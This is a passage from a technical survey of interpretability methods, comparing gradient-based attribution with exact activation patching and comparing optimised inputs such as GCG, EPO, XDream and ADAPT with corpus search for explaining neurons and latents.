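Since the exact change is d times the average slope, an obvious remedy is to measure the slope at several points and average. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced this in 2017 as integrated gradients, a method for attributing an output to input features. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which applies it to latents, uses ten points:

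estimate = (new value − present value) × (mean gradient at N points between them)

For the sigmoid's move from 6 to −2, gradients at ten equally spaced points starting at 6 give an estimated fall of 0.83, against a true fall of 0.88. A single gradient at the midpoint, x = 2, is slightly closer here, at 0.84. *Whose Effect Is It?* likewise found that midpoint gradients gave estimates close to the exact effect, and that gradients at the starting point, which attribution patching uses, had larger errors. But a single midpoint gradient can also be far off. For a move from 6 to −6, the midpoint is at the steepest part of the curve, so the estimated fall is 3, although the sigmoid can't fall by more than 1.

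The compute a gradient estimate needs depends on which activations it changes. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) distinguish two versions. One changes a single attention head at a time and holds everything else fixed. If the gradient is taken at enough points along that change, the estimate must converge to the head's exact patching effect. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so ten points per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which Zhang and Wang estimate would take 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching would need only 1,024 forward passes per prompt. Because this version takes more compute than the measurement it approximates, it is useful mainly as a benchmark for other estimates.

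The other version moves all components together and needs only ten passes in total. *Crosscoding Through Time* relies on this saving to score all its latents at once. But it answers a different question. Suppose an output is the product of two components, and both move from 0 to 1. Moving either one alone changes nothing, so both exact patching effects are 0. Moving both together raises the output to 1, and integrated gradients gives each component a half. Neither method has made an error, and extra points wouldn't bring them closer. (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists further variants for internal components, including one called conductance, which counts only the part of the gradient that flows through the component.)

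### Flagging and correcting curvature

Zhang and Wang instead compute the squared term of the Taylor expansion. They don't need the whole Hessian, which would be enormous. A second backward pass, through the calculation of the gradient itself, gives the product Hδ directly. From this they derive a warning flag that needs no exact measurement:

R = |½δᵀHδ| ÷ |∇M·δ|

When R is far below 1, the squared term is small compared with the estimate, but when R is near 1, curvature could cancel the estimate or double it. R is about 4 when the sigmoid's input moves from 6 to −2, so that estimate is flagged, even though adding the squared term would not correct it.

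In a test on 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, the flag with a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had estimates that bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all components had bad estimates, so a flagged component was a little over twice as likely to have one as a component picked at random.

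The flag also assumes that the function is smooth. In the earlier food and music neuron example, the gradient estimate for the flute sentence was 2 and the exact value was 7. The music term is perfectly flat at the blank sentence, so its curvature there is also zero. R is therefore 0, and the flag would mark the estimate as reliable.

Zhang and Wang correct an estimate by adding the squared term, either once or in several short steps that each start from a new point. Using K steps divides the bound on the remaining error by K². For the sigmoid's long move, five steps give an estimated fall of 0.92, compared with the true fall of 0.88. Ten-point integrated gradients is about as close and uses the same number of backward passes.

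The comparison covered 14 combinations of model and task, three of them in the most detail. In the indirect-object task, a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The error is the average gap between the estimated and exact effects for the five attention heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

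| Model and task | Gradient only | Squared term, one step | Squared term, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual completion | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

On GPT-2, the correction nearly removes the error. On Pythia-410M, a single step doubles the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to changes too large for the expansion to approximate well. Five steps bring the error slightly below its original level.

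Curvature can't fully explain the errors in the last two rows. Integrated gradients for a single head should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but on Pythia-410M the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. Another source of error could be numerical precision or a mismatch between the estimated and measured quantities.

The correction improves estimates for typical heads much more than for the top five. In a separate set of runs, it cut the median error over all heads from 5.1% to 1.3% on GPT-2 and from 7.4% to 0.8% on Gemma 2 2B. Most of the uncorrected estimates were already good enough for ranking, so typical heads needed the correction least.

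In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 (counting both from 0) belongs to the circuit that earlier researchers identified for indirect objects. Its exact effect is 0.765, which ranks it 7th of 144 heads. Its gradient estimate is 0.174, which ranks it 27th, too low for any short list. The flag is 1.32, well over the threshold. Adding the squared term raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Across all 144 heads, attribution patching recovered 19 of the true top 20, and the corrected version recovered all 20.

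Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the rest of the network, whereas repairs such as AtP* assume that it comes from the nonlinearity at the patched component. They found that the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. On Pythia-410M heads, their version of AtP* reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the squared term reduced it to 1.0%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to AtP*, because Kramár and colleagues designed its attention repair for patches to queries and keys, but Zhang and Wang patched head outputs.

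Correcting one head at a time saves no compute, because it takes two backward passes per head and an exact measurement takes only one forward pass. Zhang and Wang describe a batched version that handles all components in two backward passes per prompt. But a batched product yields ½δᵢᵀΣⱼHᵢⱼδⱼ for component i, which includes its interactions with every other component j. This matches the correction for patching i alone only if those interactions are small. If the flag picks out only a few components, patching them exactly is simpler.

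### Learning the error from a few measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, take that route. They noticed that on a single prompt the errors of many components share a sign, so an exact measurement of some components says something about the rest. Their method, Guided-AP, has four steps:

1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
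2. Sort the components into eight equal groups by size of estimate, draw a small pilot sample equally from all eight, and measure it exactly.
3. Add the median error of the pilot to every unmeasured estimate.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact measurements of the components with the largest estimates.

In a test on the neurons of Gemma 2 9B, Guided-AP used 256 exact measurements in a layer of 14,336 neurons. The comparison method used the same running time only to measure the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on indirect objects, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement. On Qwen3-32B, which is more than three times as large, its error was 14% to 18% lower.

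The pilot has to be representative. Taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, and applying it to the rest, raised the average error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it in two. The largest estimates have different kinds of errors from the others, which is another reason not to judge a gradient method by checking only its top candidates.

Guided-AP offers little benefit to someone who only wants to find the most important neurons, since measuring the neurons with the largest estimates also found nearly all of the true top ten. It can help estimate the values of the remaining thousands, but how much depends on the task. On indirect objects, Guided-AP brought the average error below 1% of the average effect in 2.1 seconds per layer, compared with 16.4 seconds for measuring the largest estimates. On subject–verb agreement, 32 exact measurements met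 the same target in 0.4 seconds, while Guided-AP took 1.25. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target, with an average error of 1.2%.

A second version learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts and corrects for it on later ones. For the average effects of attention heads on factual completion, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with no exact measurements on the new prompts. On indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction raised the error by 52%. Zhang, Zheng and Wang suspect selection bias, because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the estimates were large. They project that, where the correction helps, it will have saved as much computation as it took to learn after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

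### Conditions for agreement

Kramár and colleagues expect gradient estimates to work better for neurons and heads than for whole layers, because patching a layer is a larger change. Zhang and Wang's measurements in Pythia-410M are consistent with this. The median error was 4% for attention heads and 45% for the residual stream, the running total to which all components add their outputs. For about 2,500 latents in each of two layers of GPT-2, the estimated and exact effects had a correlation above 0.999.

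A gradient estimate is closer to the exact measurement when curvature is low, which depends partly on where the researcher patches. Replacing a neuron's value just before its nonlinearity has the same exactly measured effect as replacing it just after, but the gradient estimate has to approximate the nonlinearity only when the patch comes before it. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for patches before the nonlinearity and 4% for patches after it.

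Whether the estimate matches also depends on the output score. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, recommend the difference between the logits (the raw scores before softmax) of two answers, because most patching effects are roughly linear on that scale. With KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities have moved from the original ones, attribution patching gives every component an effect of exactly 0. As Syed and colleagues point out, KL divergence is zero in the unpatched model and can't be negative, so the unpatched model is at a minimum and every gradient there is zero.

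For a gradient estimate to match an exact measurement, the change must not start on a flat part of the curve and then leave it. Attention weights close to 0 or 1 are the usual warning sign of this saturation, but log-probabilities can also saturate.

A small estimate is trustworthy only if it doesn't come from large positive and negative terms cancelling out. GradDrop tests for this, and averaging absolute estimates over many prompts makes it less likely that a component is missed on all of them.

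Even when all four conditions hold, the measured agreement depends on which items are compared. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared integrated gradients with the measured effects of ablating tokens and found a lower correlation when it included every token, probably because most tokens have scores near zero, where noise determines their ranking.

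## Comparing the strongest corpus inputs with optimised inputs

Replacing one word with another is a large change, so a gradient often predicts its effect badly. Most methods that build optimised inputs still use gradients, but only to guide the search. A forward pass then measures the unit's true value on the finished input, so a bad gradient can't inflate that value. However, it can lead the optimiser to an input that activates the unit less than one already in the corpus.

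### Why gradient ascent suits images better than text

Gradient ascent suits images because a pixel can take any brightness between black and white, so every small step produces another image that the network can process. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports that plain ascent gives noisy pictures, so researchers add constraints of their own choosing to make them look more natural.

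Pixels can be adjusted gradually, but a token is one entry in a fixed vocabulary, with none halfway between "horse" and "boat". Gradient ascent can instead adjust a token's embedding, the list of numbers the model converts it into, but the optimised embedding usually doesn't match any word. When Poerner and colleagues optimised embeddings this way, the results had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no similarity.

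### Relaxing words to probabilities

One remedy is to optimise a mixture of words. Looking up a word's embedding is equivalent to multiplying the embedding matrix by a row of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the chosen word and 0 for the rest. The optimiser can start from a row of arbitrary numbers, improve it by gradient ascent, and choose the word with the largest number at the end. Without a constraint, the numbers can become very large or negative, which never happened in training. Applying a softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1.

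Even then, the best mixture may consist of words that each give a low value on their own. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and the unit outputs their product. The words "salt" (2, 0) and "pepper" (0, 2) both give 0, while "soup" (0.5, 0.5) gives 0.25. The optimiser settles on an equal mixture of salt and pepper, (1, 1), which gives 1. Rounding that mixture to either word gives 0. A search of the three-word vocabulary would find "soup".

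The Gumbel softmax forces the mixture towards a single word while still allowing gradients. From the current probabilities p it computes

mixture = softmax((log p + g) / τ), where g = −log(−log u)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each word, and τ is the temperature. Choosing the largest entry is the same as drawing a word at random with probabilities p. For example, if three words have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and noise values g of 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3, the mixture at a temperature of 1 is 0.29, 0.64 and 0.07. At a temperature of 0.1, the second word has over 99.9% of the weight. The optimiser lowers the temperature gradually, so it can move smoothly at first and works with almost pure words by the end.

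### Five-word inputs for 160 neurons

Poerner and colleagues tested these methods on their own version of Imaginet, the caption network that Kádár and colleagues had searched. They trained it on 566,435 captions. One half of the network predicts the next word of a caption, and the other predicts visual features of the scene the caption describes. For each of 160 randomly chosen output neurons, they compared the strongest five-word sequence from corpus search with the sequences that four kinds of optimisation produced.

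Optimising embeddings directly, optimising word mixtures without a softmax, and optimising them with an ordinary softmax all did worse than corpus search. The fourth method, the Gumbel softmax, did better. A paired t-test, which compares the two methods neuron by neuron, gave t values of 23.5 for the visual half and 33.6 for the language half. Each test covered 160 neurons, so the average gap was 1.9 standard deviations (23.5/√160) for the visual half and 2.7 (33.6/√160) for the language half. If the gaps were roughly normally distributed, optimisation would have beaten corpus search for about 97% of neurons or more.

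They also tested the hidden layer. Single neurons there easily reach their upper limit, so they maximised the average activation of groups of neurons that tend to be active together. The Gumbel softmax again beat corpus search, with t values of 14.1 and 21.7.

One of the output neurons scores "race" as the next word. The caption fragment that activated it most strongly was "finish line at a horse", at 9.45. The optimised sequence, "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they" (the misspelling comes from the model's vocabulary), reached 13.32, which is 1.41 times as high. Poerner and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to both horse and motorbike racing, whereas corpus search showed only horse racing. The two inputs support this conclusion, but they are only one optimised sequence and one caption fragment. A list of the top 20 fragments might well have included motorbikes.

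The comparison is more convincing on the worry about grammar. The top caption fragments for the visual half contain words such as "a" and "and", but the optimised inputs rarely do, which suggests that those words were there only because captions normally include them. In the language half, some optimised inputs still ended grammatically just before the predicted word, such as "campbell lawn raincoat under an" for "umbrella". This supports the view that the language half had learned some syntax.

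### Optimised inputs that are not text

An optimiser can reach much higher activations if its result doesn't have to be text. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2023) optimised a single input position for each of 924 BERT neurons, using a mixture of words that could take any values. It also ran all 30,522 vocabulary items through the model one at a time to find the strongest single word for each neuron. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, about 33 times the average of 1.28 for the best words.

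The optimised inputs did not resemble words. Their average similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, lower than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15). For 99.7% of the neurons, the word nearest to the optimised input was not the word that activated the neuron most.

Baeumel and colleagues argue that real words use only about 3% of a neuron's potential, so explaining a neuron by its strongest word can't be faithful. They criticise the Gumbel softmax for the same reason, since it excludes every input that lies between words. But BERT is only given words in use, so activations that no text can produce don't affect its behaviour there, and an activation ratio of 33 from such inputs isn't evidence that the corpus lacks anything. The result may be better evidence that single neurons are poor units of explanation. When Baeumel and colleagues optimised for 250 to 450 neurons together, the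 resulting vectors did seem close in meaning to words.

### Swapping tokens

The other remedy uses real tokens throughout. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, turned to it because earlier attempts with the Gumbel softmax had failed on BERT. The basic method is called greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG. It starts from a prompt of fixed length and repeats four steps:

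1. Run the model forwards and backwards to get the gradient at each token's embedding.
2. Estimate the gain from every possible swap as (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient.
3. Keep the most promising tokens for each position and draw a few dozen swaps from them at random.
4. Run the model on each changed prompt and keep the one that activates the unit most.

The second step applies the first-order estimate used in attribution patching to token swaps. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, one backward pass gives estimates for all 2.56 million single-token swaps. Like other staged searches, this one can miss a good swap, because a swap with a low estimate is never tested with a forward pass.

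GCG can also get stuck even if every estimate is right. The neuron in the earlier example has the value 2f + 5·max(0, m − 1) for f food words and m music words, so a prompt of four food words gives 8. Swapping one food word for a music word lowers the value to 6, so the optimiser rejects the swap. Swapping two would give 9, and swapping all four would give 15. Because GCG changes one word at a time, it stops at 8, which is also the corpus maximum in that example.

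Thompson and colleagues' method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), is designed to avoid such traps. It keeps eight prompts and creates 32 variants of each in every round. Each of the eight slots has a different penalty for text to which the model assigns a low probability, so the final set ranges from fluent prompts to gibberish with higher activations. Every 30 rounds, EPO restarts from just one of the prompts and discards the rest.

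In 60 runs of EPO from different random prompts on one neuron of Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, the best activation per run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Two people who each did one run could therefore report ratios between optimised and corpus activations that differ by a factor of four. Extra runs reduce the chance of missing a strong pattern. If one run in five finds it, a single run misses it 80% of the time, but ten runs all miss it only 11% of the time.

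The neuron responds to ways of introducing an example. The optimiser found "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", as well as the misspelling "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie for example". Thompson and colleagues point out that finding such inputs in a corpus would mean scanning a great deal of text. The combinations pack several ordinary triggers into one short prompt, which shows how optimised inputs can activate a neuron more strongly than corpus text does without revealing a new concept.

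### Exceeding the corpus without gradients

Optimisation can exceed the corpus maximum without gradients. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) describes a method intended for neurons in a living brain, where gradients are not available. Xiao and Kreiman tested it on units of image-recognition networks, using only each unit's value for each image.

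Their method, XDream, combines a genetic algorithm with an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into a picture. Each generation has 20 codes. The program generates the pictures, records the unit's values, and selects parents for the next generation with probability proportional to

weight = exp((value − lowest value) / k), where k is half the standard deviation of the 20 values

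A picture that scores one standard deviation higher than another is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to become a parent. Each new code takes half of its numbers from each of two parents, and then the program adds random noise to half of the new code's numbers. After 500 generations, the unit has processed 10,000 images.

Xiao and Kreiman compared XDream's optimised images with all 1,431,167 images in a version of ImageNet, a standard image collection. For a unit trained to detect goldfish, the best of 10,000 random ImageNet images scored 30.67, and the best in the whole collection, a goldfish photograph, scored 40.55. XDream reached 72.42, which is 1.79 times the photograph's score, and tested fewer than 1% as many images as the full search.

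The same result held widely in the journal version, *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020), which covers 28 layers of seven networks, with about 100 units in each. In 26 of the layers, the optimised images activated the units significantly more strongly than the best ImageNet image did. In the other two, early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, they were not significantly better than even the best of 10,000 random images.

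XDream needs a good space to search. When Xiao and Kreiman replaced its generator with raw pixels, it worked poorly in all but an early layer. The generator had already learned from ImageNet how to produce pictures that resemble real images. XDream's images also produced stronger responses than the corpus images in a network trained on photographs of places, so the generator and the network don't need to share training data.

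However, XDream doesn't always find the strongest image. In the output layer of one network, starting from each unit's 20 strongest ImageNet images gave higher final activations than starting from its weakest ones, so 10,000 images were not enough to reach the maximum from every start. This suggests using corpus search to find starting points for optimisers as well as to check their results.

### What limits the text optimisers

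Cardoso and colleagues compared four text optimisers on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers. They chose latents that varied in how often they activate, how many different tokens activate them, and whether the activation is confined to one token or spread across a passage.

They measured success by the activation ratio and by activation rank, which is the optimised prompt's place among the 15 strongest corpus examples after removing duplicates. Rank 1 means the prompt is stronger than all 15, and rank 16 means it is weaker than all of them. Rank is less sensitive than the ratio to a single extreme example. If the top corpus example scores 100, the next 14 score about 40 and the prompt scores 50, the ratio is 0.5 but the rank is 2.

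Their own optimiser, ADAPT, found a stronger input than GCG for 70.4% of the latents, EPO for 78.6%, and a gradient-free beam search for 84.0%. The beam search keeps the best 128 prompts at each step and extends them with tokens the model considers likely. It was a little weaker than GCG overall but did slightly better in the last layers. The two often failed on different latents, and ADAPT uses both, which probably explains why it did well in every layer.

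Cardoso and colleagues then checked how well the gradient ranks possible swaps. For 50 latents, they replayed earlier GCG runs and tested swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient scores. Swaps that raised the activation were spread almost evenly across those ranks, though the highest-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. They call the gradient estimate noisy, but 1,024 tokens are only the top 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, those with better gradient scores yielded more improvements. So the gradient seems useful for discarding most of the vocabulary but poor at ranking the tokens that remain.

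Gradient scores also miss some helpful swaps. When the model's own next-token probabilities supplied the candidates, a sizeable group of helpful swaps had some of the worst gradient scores. Most were punctuation and formatting tokens. GCG would never have tested them, but ADAPT can, because it takes half of its swaps from the model's predictions.

The starting point and chance both affect the result. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same prompt for each of 50 mostly difficult latents. The median gap between the highest and lowest final activation was 20% of the corpus maximum. A prompt written by the model was a better starting point than random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

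### A benchmark with a different winner

*ContextBench* makes a similar comparison but ranks the methods differently. It has 205 latents, and the detailed results cover the 102 from Gemma 2 2B. EPO achieved a higher peak activation than GCG for 92% of latents, whereas Cardoso and colleagues found that GCG beat EPO for 63%.

Part of the reason may be that *ContextBench* counts only reasonably fluent outputs, and most GCG outputs are not fluent. But EPO's average was also higher across all outputs, at 3.33 times the reference value compared with 2.18 for GCG, so fluency can't be the whole explanation. A more likely reason is that the studies divided the computation differently. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG on six prompts independently and took the best, while EPO's six prompts tend to converge on small variations of one another.

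*ContextBench* also tested two extensions of EPO. EPO-Assist periodically has GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write new variants of the current prompts. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that activate the latent most and has another model rewrite most of the rest. The table gives the share of latents for which each method beat the corpus examples, again counting only reasonably fluent text. For each column, the optimisers targeted the score shown.

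| Method | Beat corpus examples on peak activation | Beat corpus examples on mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 95% | 67% |
| EPO-Assist | 95% | 58% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 97% | 50% |
| GCG | 69% | 75% |
| GPT-4o alone, given the corpus examples | 17% | 26% |

EPO-Inpainting almost always beat the corpus on peak activation but only half the time on mean activation. The corpus examples should have been easier to beat on the mean, because the database had selected them by peak. GCG was the weakest of the four optimisers on peak activation but the strongest on the mean. A claim that optimised inputs are stronger than corpus inputs therefore needs to specify whether it refers to peak or mean activation.

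The reference values in *ContextBench* are also unreliable for at least some latents. *ContextBench* divides each activation by the highest value among the corpus examples, so no corpus example should score above 1, but one scores 35.4. A ratio above 1 in this benchmark therefore doesn't always mean that a prompt exceeded the corpus maximum. The stored maximum and the new measurement may have used different amounts of surrounding text. Rerunning the top corpus examples in the same program that scores the optimised inputs would fix the problem.

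Some individual cases are more informative than the averages. The corpus examples for one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but the optimisers got higher activations by naming famous people from the past. Another latent had a misleading description in the database. GPT-4o followed the description and wrote prompts that activated the latent weakly, while the optimisers, which had no access to the description, found that the latent mostly responds to the number 1.

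### How to read an activation ratio

A ratio below 1 is evidence of a weak optimiser only if the optimiser could have produced the stronger corpus input. ADAPT prompts are ten tokens long, so a latent that responds to a whole paragraph of French may never reach its corpus maximum on one. To test whether length explains the gap, one can cut the top corpus passage to ten tokens around its peak and run the model again. If the shortened passage still activates the latent more strongly than the optimised prompt does, the optimiser missed a stronger input of the same length.

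It takes several runs to conclude that a method has failed, because runs from the same start typically differ by 20% of the corpus maximum. A method that often exceeds a ratio of 1 could therefore give 0.9 in a single run.

If the ratio is above 1 and the optimised input is one the model could really receive, the corpus lacks the strongest input. The size of the ratio adds little information, because it also depends on the size of the corpus and how close the optimiser came to the true maximum.

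A few latents can dominate an average of ratios. When the *ContextBench* optimisers targeted mean activation, EPO's best outputs averaged 17.6 times the reference value, but the median ratio was 4.1. The median, or the share of latents with a ratio above 1, gives a better idea of what to expect for a new latent.

The content of the inputs matters most when the ratio is near 1. If the optimised input and the top corpus items show the same pattern, the two methods support each other, although both may have missed something. If they show different patterns, the unit may respond to several things about equally, which can be tested by combining the patterns in one input. In the food and music example, four food words score 8, and two food words with two music words score 9, so replacing half of the food words with music words does not lower the score, as it would for a neuron that responded only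 to food.

Cardoso and colleagues built such combinations for pairs of latents. One latent responds to the Marvel films and another to magnets, and the optimiser found a prompt containing "Stark magnet" that activates both (Tony Stark is a Marvel character). However, no input can strongly activate two latents that need different tokens at the same position.

### Does a higher activation give a better explanation?

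Poerner and colleagues assume that inputs with higher activation represent the neuron better. The activation ratio matters for interpretation only if this is at least roughly true.

Borowski and colleagues tested how well each kind of image helps people predict a network's responses. In each trial, a participant looked at reference images that activated part of an image-recognition network strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The reference images were either optimised or natural ones from ImageNet. In the main experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with natural ones, where chance was 50%. They were also more confident with natural images, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

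A second experiment, with 23 participants, gave the same result for experts and novices. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for optimised images and 73% for natural ones. Choosing units whose optimised images looked especially clear, rather than at random, made no significant difference.

If the optimised images activated their units more strongly than the natural ones, as they usually did in Xiao and Kreiman's networks, then stronger inputs gave worse explanations. However, the test favours natural images. The photographs people had to judge were also ImageNet images, chosen from those with the highest and lowest activations, so the correct answer often resembled the natural reference images. Borowski and colleagues reasonably chose natural photographs because people mostly need to understand what a network does with natural inputs, but this means the result applies to predictions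 about inputs like those in the corpus. The advantage of natural images could disappear or reverse on unusual inputs, which are the main reason to optimise.

The human ratings for ADAPT suggest the opposite. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged optimised prompts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the corpus examples). For GCG prompts, the rating and the activation ratio correlated at 0.65, and almost all prompts with ratios above 1 were easy to interpret. ADAPT prompts usually had higher activations and got significantly better ratings. A moderate fluency penalty made little difference to the ratings, although Thompson and colleagues had introduced one partly to make prompts easier to understand.

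These ratings compare optimised prompts with each other, so they don't contradict Borowski and colleagues. A low ratio usually means that the optimiser never found the pattern, and such a prompt can't explain much. At higher ratios, further gains may add nothing to the explanation. The scale also favours agreement with the corpus, because the raters could see the top corpus examples and only a prompt that matched them could get a 5. A prompt that revealed something missing from the corpus would have scored lower. Ten of the 60 latents were included because their ratios were above 1, and adding cases from one end of a range tends to raise a correlation.

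Even the input that produces a unit's highest possible activation shows only the top of its range. Xiao and Kreiman caution that finding the best input, or even a varied set of them, doesn't fully characterise a unit. In Pythia-12B, activations of the "example" neuron above 5 almost always came from phrases that introduce examples, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. An explanation based only on the strongest inputs would be clear but wouldn't apply to much of the neuron's activity.

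A more serious problem is that an optimised input can produce a high activation for reasons unrelated to ordinary inputs. *ADAPT* cites causal grounding as an advantage of optimisation, because the constructed input causes the activation. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows why that isn't enough. It describes networks deliberately altered so that optimising a unit produces an arbitrary picture unrelated to what the unit does with natural images, and reports that ordinary networks also process optimised images quite differently from natural ones.

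A simple version of such a unit has two parts and a switch:

value = A(x) if x looks like a natural image, B(x) otherwise

Suppose someone builds a unit that computes one function, A, on natural photographs and another, B, on other inputs. A corpus search of natural photographs measures only A. An optimiser that starts from noise increases B, so the input it finds activates the unit but gives no information about the unit's normal behaviour. The ratio of the optimised activation to the highest corpus activation does not reveal the problem, because the builder can give B any maximum. The only visible sign is that the optimised image and the top corpus images differ in content, but they would also differ if the unit responded to several things. Comparing the activations that the two kinds of input produce in earlier layers can help distinguish these cases. If the two kinds of input reach the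 unit by largely separate routes, the optimised image is poor evidence about what the unit does with photographs.

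## What a complete search of a corpus still misses

An optimiser can build inputs that activate a unit for reasons unrelated to ordinary text or photographs. A corpus search avoids this problem because it lists only existing items. But the list is complete only for one corpus and one score, and researchers usually draw a wider conclusion from it, such as "this neuron detects song titles".

### One neuron, four collections of text

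One BERT neuron seems to detect song titles when the corpus consists of questions from the website Quora. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four collections with the same model and compared the results: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other samples of Wikipedia and 198,085 sentences from online novels. BERT adds a marker token to the start of each text, and its last layer outputs 768 numbers at that token, which serve as a summary of the whole text. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as a neuron and looked at the ten texts in each collection that activated it most.

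The top Quora questions for neuron 221 ask what a particular song means. The top passages from the question-answering dataset begin with a date, such as 15 September 1940. The top sentences from the novels describe someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher who had searched only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

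To find out how common this is, two annotators judged each list of ten sentences without knowing whether it held a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 lists for neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random lists. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. That average probably comes from few neurons, because the 25 lists include only five to eight from each collection.

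The annotators found patterns just as often, in 27 of 33 lists, when the ranking used a random direction instead of a neuron. So a clear pattern among the top ten is weak evidence that the model uses that neuron for anything in particular.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the effect partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on one subject lie close together in the 768-dimensional space, so the ten furthest in almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a subject. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences in a given direction come from a different cluster in each collection. Unusual sentences contribute too. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others take 48% of all top-ten places, but such sentences don't fully explain the effect, which remained when the researchers removed the most distant 10%.

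Searching a more varied corpus helps, because a description that has to fit questions, encyclopaedia articles and novels can't be as narrow as one that only has to fit questions. But merging the collections doesn't ensure this, because the search still returns a single top-ten list, and the collection with the highest values can fill it. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top-ten activations of each neuron between pairs of collections, and the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, a merged list would come entirely from one collection and hide the other's pattern.

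Keeping a separate list for each kind of text avoids this and takes no extra runs of the model, only a little more memory. A researcher can then write a description from some of the lists and test it on the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly recommend running experiments on several datasets. Apart from an informal look at two earlier layers, they studied only one summary token in the last layer of one model, so their evidence doesn't show how often latents have the same problem.

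### Tokens missing from the examples

Even a varied corpus lacks most of the text that a model could receive. For one set of latents in Gemma 2 2B, the stored examples on Neuronpedia come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or 4.7 million tokens. That is an average of about 18 tokens per vocabulary entry, and because common words make up most of any text, many entries must appear rarely or never. An expression that occurs on average once in ten million tokens has a 62% chance of being absent from a sample this size.

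*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a program that uses a language model to choose each test) that can find activating text without a corpus. The agent places each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma's vocabulary after the start-of-text marker and records the latent's activation. If this reveals little, the agent can repeat the scan with other words around the token.

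For one latent in layer 18, Neuronpedia had 45 examples, most of which featured the English word "the". The scan found 22 activating tokens, none of which appeared in those examples. The strongest were "InThe" and "inthe", with activations of 40.3 and 29.0, followed by the Italian words "Nei", "Nella" and "Nel", which mean "in the". The scan also found related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. Together, these tokens suggest that the latent responds to expressions for "in the" in many languages, which would be hard to guess from the stored examples.

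In an earlier trial with six templates, the agent found that the programming keyword "endforeach" strongly activates a latent in layer 6. The keyword ranked first in five templates and second in the other, with activations from 23.4 to 32.5. It didn't appear in the stored examples either.

Liu and colleagues claim only that the available examples don't contain the tokens, which may well occur in the underlying corpus. The database keeps a short list of examples for each latent. If passages with "the" activated the layer 18 latent more strongly than the Italian words did, the Italian words would have been left off the list however often they occurred. Searching the corpus text for the missing tokens and running the model on the passages found would show whether the tokens are absent from the corpus or were kept off the list by stronger examples.

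The agent tests a description by having a language model write some prompts that fit it and others that fall just outside it. The score combines the share of the first set that activates the latent with the share of the second set that doesn't. For the layer 18 latent, the description "Italian prepositional articles" scored perfectly on both. Yet it leaves out the English "the" in the stored examples and the two tokens that activated the latent most strongly in the scan. A description can pass this test while covering only part of what activates the latent.

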